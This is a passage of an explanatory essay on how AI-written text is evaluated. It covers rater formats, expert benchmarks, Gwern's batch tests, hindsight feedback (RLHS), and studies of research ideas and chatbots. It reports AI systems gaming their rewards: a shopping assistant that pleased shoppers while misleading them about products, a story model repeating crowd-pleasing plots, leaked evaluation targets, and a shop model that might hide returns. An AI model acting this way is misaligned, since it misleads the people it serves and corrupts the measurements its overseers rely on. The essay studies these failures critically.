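| Students, marking errors | 42.7% |
| Students, marks from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students, best and worst | 82.1% |
| Professional translators, marks from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
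| AI judge (GPT-4o mini), marking errors | 9.6% |

The students' error counts thus wrongly rated 57% of the human translations as no better than the machzine translations. When the same students instead chose the best and worst translations, they usually identified the human version. The paper's abstract gives their success rate as 80–100%, but the detailed results range from 66.7% for German into English to 95.0% for German into Chinese.

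Counting errors works badly for literature because a good translator departs from the original on purpose. In one passage, the translator rendered "griffins" as "monster" because griffins have no cultural meaning for Chinese readers, and a student rater marked this as a mistake. A literal translation gives a rater little to mark. Nearly 17% of GPT-4o's passages had no errors, though they were still weaker in wording or style. A developer who trained a system to minimise errors would push it towards the flat, literal prose that machine translators already tend to produce.

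Best–worst scaling did better partly because it doesn't allow ties. The first two formats do, and the researchers counted a tie as a failure. Even so, random choice would have found the human translation only 20% to 25% of the time. The samples were small, with about 15 to 23 passages per language pair and one student for each. The test also can't show whether a format would identify a machine translation that was better than the human one, because it counts only a preference for the human translation as success.

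Best–worst scaling is efficient too, because choosing the best and worst of four texts settles five of the six pairwise comparisons. But it doesn't show a developer what to fix, and it relies on an overall impression. A smooth translation that changes the author's meaning could beat an accurate one if raters don't check the original.

Comparisons also give no fixed scale. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a short-story benchmark that switched from marks out of 10 to comparisons between models. A model's rating could then change just because new competitors had joined, even if its stories stayed the same. Epoch AI kept the old marks and stopped updating its copy of the results. To know whether its stories have improved since last year, a company would need to include last year's stories in each new round.

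### Paying writers to compare

If students and crowds miss what experts notice, an evaluator with enough money can hire experts for every comparison. For Hemingway-bench, Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers from its own platform make more than 5,000 blind comparisons. They gave each response an overall score and eight narrower ones, including truthfulness, coherence, humour and how well it met the user's unstated intentions. The tasks include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry.

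The judges' comments show how slower reading can change a judgement. One writer found the opening of a story by the Chinese model Kimi confusing, but by the third paragraph thought it creative and original. Surge says that visitors to public arenas often spend only seconds on a comparison, and such a reader could easily have voted for the clearer, duller story. In another task, a mother wanted a text message to send to a partner she was leaving. EQ-Bench's grader preferred a reply formatted like a formal document and praised its organisation and transitions, which a text message doesn't need.

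When Surge AI introduced its *Hemingway-bench* ranking, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places. In a later version, Claude Fable 5 is first with 1,118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash is second with 1,075. If these are ordinary Elo points, professional writers would choose Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.6 Flash about 56% of the time.

Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion that good evaluation needs paid experts. Its examples all make expert judges look good, and its most striking statistic, that EQ-Bench agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", is the lowest figure it found. Its description of the method omits how often the writers agreed with one another. An agreement rate of 43% is poor even if two writers typically agree on only 60% of pairs, and much worse if they agree on 85%. The ranking may still be right, and the finding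 that AI graders overrate ornate prose fits Heilig's experiments, but an independent repeat would be more convincing.

A panel of experts is harder to fool than a fixed program, though a developer could still train a model to suit the panel's taste. Surge, which runs the benchmark, also sells training data, so a model trained on the preferences of Surge's writers may have an advantage when similar writers judge the results. Outsiders could check for this by having writers unconnected to Surge judge the same responses. They could also add a few pieces of well-written nonsense to the entries to test the judges' attention.

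### Judging a batch instead of a single text

Every method so far scores one text, or one pair, at a time. Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, argues that this is why creative scores are so easy to exploit. A pseudonymous essayist who has written about language models for years, Gwern points out that a model can win by producing the same crowd-pleasing story again and again, since no single copy looks repetitive. Baldo and colleagues' model did almost exactly that with its galactic stories. Gwern proposes about two dozen automatic tests that look at a model's outputs together, among them:

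- **Telephone Game:** The model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before it repeats itself.
- **Odd One Out:** The model receives a list of ideas and has to produce one as different from them as possible.
- **Star Chameleon:** Each model continues texts that other models began, and judges try to tell the original author's continuation from the imitations. A model with a strong house style gives itself away.
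- **Shaggy Dog Storytelling Contest:** The model has to write a story with no point. Other models then say what its moral is, and the more their answers agree, the lower the score.

These tests target faults that readers of a single story can't see. Gwern offers them as ideas and reports no results, so nobody yet knows whether high scores would go with better fiction. A model that inserts random words would also do well on most of them. It would never repeat itself in the Telephone Game, would produce something very unlike everything on the list in Odd One Out, and would leave other models with no agreed moral for its shaggy-dog story. The tests therefore need a check that each text is any good, which means relying again on the judge whose taste caused the problem.

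Gwern warns of this danger in a test called Copycat, where models finish stories that famous authors began. An AI judge might prefer an ending that forces a tidy moral onto the story. Gwern suggests asking other models to match endings with openings instead. If a model gives every story the same conclusion, its endings will be hard to match. Matching has a right answer, so the score doesn't depend on the judge's taste, though a model could make matching easy by repeating names from the opening.

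The proposal that best screens out nonsense uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. A model answers each problem in many ways. The evaluator discards any answer that is wrong by a factor of more than 100 and measures the variety of the rest. Random words score nothing because they don't produce a usable number. An advertiser could do the same by generating 50 descriptions of the jacket, discarding those that contradict its test results, and scoring the variety of the rest. Fiction has no such filter, so measuring variety in stories still depends on someone deciding which ones are worth reading.

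## Judging by what happens later

A buyer who reads a description of a rain jacket can only guess whether the jacket keeps out the rain until they wear it in a storm. An evaluator can therefore ask for the rating later, once the judge has seen what the text led to, or replace the rating with a result, such as whether the buyer returned the jacket. The delay helps only if the judge learns something in the meantime, so waiting a month doesn't help if the buyer never wears the jacket.

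### Rating a shopping assistant after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on a shopping assistant that, like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, knew more about three products than the shopper did. Each shopper needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wanted to pay as little as possible for it. Training had three steps:

1. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper. It talked to the assistants of two stores and decided in each store whether to buy.
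2. It then said which store had served it better. With immediate feedback, it answered straight after the decision. With hindsight feedback, it first learned whether its purchase had the feature.
3. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train a small model, Llama 2 7B, as the assistant.

They scored the result for the shopper as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

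If two suitable televisions cost $800 and $1,000, buying the dearer one scores 0.8.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the small model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet nearly all shoppers were very satisfied. Satisfaction rose and utility fell during training with immediate feedback, a clear case of over-optimisation. Hindsight feedback raised utility to +0.18, which is still modest, since a shopper who never buys anything scores 0.

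Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Each person had a feature to look for, asked the assistant about it or about prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
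|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who had only the first ratings would have judged the two assistants equal. Those ratings correlated with utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. Asking the same kind of customer the same question had therefore stopped being informative once training targeted the customer's answer.

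The participants weren't spending their own money and learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. The study therefore shows how one extra fact changes a rating, and living with a purchase would change it more. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers happened to draw.

### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

A model simulated the outcomes during training, and no real shopper bought anything. It may seem odd that simulated outcomes could make an assistant more honest.

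Suppose a jacket is worth +1 to its buyer if it keeps out a storm and −1 if it doesn't. A reader who thinks the jacket has a probability *b* of keeping out the storm expects a purchase to be worth 2*b* − 1. A pitch that raises *b* from 0.3 to 0.9 raises this expectation from −0.4 to +0.8, and an immediate rating rises with it. Now suppose the outcome comes from a simulator that hasn't seen the pitch and uses its own probability *q*. The average purchase is then worth 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.3, that is −0.4 whatever the pitch said, so a false promise lowers the score by leading more people to buy.

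Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can even be inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. This is only partly right, because the assistant's pitch can't change the simulated result of a purchase but can change how many people buy. If the true probability is 0.3 and the simulator uses 0.6, every purchase appears to be worth +0.2, and the assistant is again rewarded for false promises. The simulator therefore has to be accurate enough to score a bad purchase as a loss.

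In the experiment, the outcome was whether a product had a listed feature, which was easy to simulate. Even the small model did it well enough to bring utility above zero. It is much harder to simulate whether a jacket's seams will last three winters.

A buyer also learns nothing about the products they didn't choose. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals full information about the products, but real customers seldom get that.

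The length of the wait also matters. If each month's events count for a fraction γ of the previous month's, a bound in the paper implies that events after the first *n* months can account for at most γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two assistants. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 28% after one year and 8% after two.

A later rating is better informed than an early one, but it isn't independent of the text if the text has changed what the buyer wants. An advertisement might persuade someone that lightness matters more than staying dry, and that person may later sincerely praise a light jacket that leaks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when an AI system can influence people's preferences. All eight either permit influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious.

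### Research ideas before and after the work

A database can supply the outcome of advice about televisions, but someone has to carry out a research idea to learn its outcome. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to do this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

In an earlier study, experts had rated short proposals for research on language models. Some came from researchers and others from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts preferred the AI's. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, assigned at random within their preferred topics and without a label showing who had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews. The scores run from 1 to 10:

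| | 19 human ideas: before → after | 24 AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The second set of reviewers had more to criticise because they could see weak experiments and missing comparisons, but this applied equally to both groups of ideas. The difference between the drops is therefore better evidence than either drop alone.

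The human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per idea. The study shows that the AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper, but it does not establish whether they were worse.

Part of the AI ideas' early appeal came from ambitious plans. One AI proposal excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would assess the results. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer marked it down for this. Planned human evaluations were dropped in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions, so the AI ideas' other weaknesses must account for most of the gap. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, but many of the methods hardly improved on simple alternatives.

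The early scores were also poor at picking out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between early and later overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For the AI ideas' excitement scores it was −0.32, though with only 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Noisy reviews would weaken any correlation, but a research manager still has little reason to trust a ranking based on early scores.

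Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. People working on human ideas spent longer on them (113 hours against 94), although reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their projects equally faithful to the proposals. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models and were small enough to finish in three months. The AI agent used a model that is now long out of date. The final scores are better informed than the first ones, but they are still opinions, and they don't show whether anyone went on to use the methods.

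### Expert labels in place of results

Some research, such as work on the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, has no result that anyone could wait for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI judges, therefore uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as the correct answers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

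The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The models gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. This bias resembles a response to surface appeal.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could score 100% on *TASTE* and still favour research that fails. The experts in Si and colleagues' study were also choosing what looked best on paper. *TASTE*'s labels may be more reliable than those experts' first ratings, because they come from confident researchers who had talked to a colleague. Discussion and filtering for confidence together raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. But a reader on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each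 proposal, including discussion.

The recorded discussions suggest how many disagreements an actual result could settle. According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which talking can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle many of those. A further 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, which no experiment would settle.

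*TastyBench*, another test of research judgment, does use a later outcome, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Its creators suspect this proxy is flawed. Citations record what other researchers noticed and found useful to mention, so they partly measure appeal themselves.

### Testing one sales pitch

A sales pitch is easier to follow up than a research proposal. A seller choosing between a plain and a vivid description of the rain jacket could collect four kinds of evidence:

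- **Immediate preference.** A panel sees both pitches, in random order, and picks one.
- **A fact check.** Someone with the jacket's test results, but not the panel's votes, checks each claim and each obvious implication.
- **Understanding a day later.** Other readers see one pitch. The next day, without the text, they say how long the jacket would keep out steady rain. A third group answers without having read either pitch.
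- **Purchases and returns.** The shop shows each visitor one pitch at random and counts the jackets sold and sent back within 60 days.

The readers who answer questions shouldn't be the customers, because a question about rain could prompt a buyer to test the jacket. Suppose that 10,000 visitors see each pitch, with these invented results:

| | Plain pitch | Vivid pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's choices | 40% | 60% |
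| False claims | 0 | 1 |
| Readers who know a day later that it suits only light rain | 70% | 25% |
| Purchases | 200 | 260 |
| Returns | 20 | 91 |
| Jackets kept | 180 | 169 |

The vivid pitch is preferred and sells 30% more jackets than the plain one. But if the seller earns $30 on each jacket kept and loses $15 on each return, the vivid pitch earns $3,705 and the plain pitch earns $5,100. The difference of 11 in jackets kept could easily be chance, but the difference of 71 in returns is very unlikely to be.

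The seller should compare returns per visitor before comparing returns per purchase. The shop assigned visitors to pitches at random, but visitors chose whether to buy, and the vivid pitch may have attracted people who send back a lot of what they order.

Other combinations of results would call for other explanations:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer it, but it fails the fact check | A false claim may be responsible for its appeal | Remove the claim and repeat the comparison |
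| It passes the fact check, but readers misunderstand the jacket a day later | True statements create a false impression, or readers forgot the details | Ask other readers immediately, and compare with people who read nothing |
| Readers understand the jacket, but few buy it | The pitch is dull, or it correctly tells people that the jacket isn't for them | Ask what kind of jacket they need |
| Readers prefer it, but sales don't rise | Liking a pitch doesn't make people want the product | Test a different price or product |
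| Sales and returns both rise | The pitch promises too much, or it attracts impulsive buyers | Ask for reasons for returns |
| Sales rise and returns don't, but readers misunderstand the jacket | Buyers haven't met heavy rain yet, or returning it is too much trouble | Ask buyers again after a storm |

The fourth row has a parallel in advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a decision about donating money with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. Yet the donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, so an evaluator who used the "convincing" ratings to predict behaviour would have been wrong.

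As with other separate scores, setting a minimum standard is safer here than adding the scores together. The seller can reject any pitch that fails the fact check or leaves most readers misinformed, then choose among the rest by how many jackets buyers keep. A pitch that informs readers well but sells few jackets may still be better by the buyer's standard, even if the seller is right not to use it.

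### Stories and songs

A story contains no promise that a reader could later test, so the closest thing to an outcome is the same reader's later response. A researcher could ask what readers remember after a week, whether they want to read the story again, or whether they would choose another by the same writer. No published study seems to do this for AI-written and human-written fiction, or to have people rate AI and human songs again after repeated listening.

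The closest evidence concerns conversation. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. After each conversation, participants rated it on scales from 0 to 100.

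In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness were about the same for both throughout. A developer who chose a chatbot after one session would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm one a month later.

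Repeat use could also have misled the developer. Over four weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, and contact with those versions increased their intention to seek AI companionship. Yet the conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. People can want more of something without enjoying it, so a high replay count wouldn't prove that listeners still liked a song. But a chatbot produces new replies each day while a song stays the same, so people may tire of the two at different rates.

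Delayed ratings of fiction would have their own problems. People remember an irritating jingle as well as a good melody, so recall alone is a poor standard. Re-reading a story can also raise its ratings just by making it familiar. Comparing AI and human stories after the same number of readings would correct for this if familiarity helps both equally.

People who come back to rate a work again also tend to be those who liked it. Suppose that 50 readers give a story 8 out of 10 and 50 give it 4, for an average of 6. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second return a month later and nobody has changed their mind, the average rises to 7.2. Researchers need to compare each person's two ratings and pay people enough that the disappointed ones return too.

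### What waiting costs

Training a model on later outcomes can be slow and expensive. Baldo and colleagues trained their story-writing model for 200 rounds. If a seller trained a model on jacket returns and had to wait 60 days for them in each round, 200 rounds would take about 33 years. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out and reviewing 43 research ideas cost about $123,000 before computing costs. Late outcomes are also rare, which is why Meta trained its advertising model on clicks instead of purchases.

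Outside events make the results even harder to interpret. In a dry month, nobody discovers that the jacket leaks, so the false pitch looks harmless. Random assignment ensures that both pitches are tested in the same weather, but it can't reveal the leak if it doesn't rain.

One way to save time is to train a model to predict outcomes from the text, as Si and colleagues suggest for research ideas. Its predictions start closer to the goal than a reader's first impression, but they are as open to over-optimisation as any other reward model's scores.

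Even real results can be a poor target. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically carries out ideas for training language models and measures how well they work. They used those measurements to train a model that proposes ideas. In one of their two tasks, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each batch got no better. An idea that failed to run received no reward, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the model learned to propose simpler ones. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

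The researchers also had to protect the measurement, because some changes proposed during development gave the model under test access to the words it was supposed to predict, which made its results look better than they were. Real results were still useful when shown to a model as examples for its next proposals. On the same task, this search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1.

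Return rates could be gamed in similar ways. A seller can lower them by writing a better description, but also by charging for return postage or hiding the returns form. A model that writes the whole shop page could learn to make returns harder, and a leaky jacket that a customer kept for that reason would count as a success.
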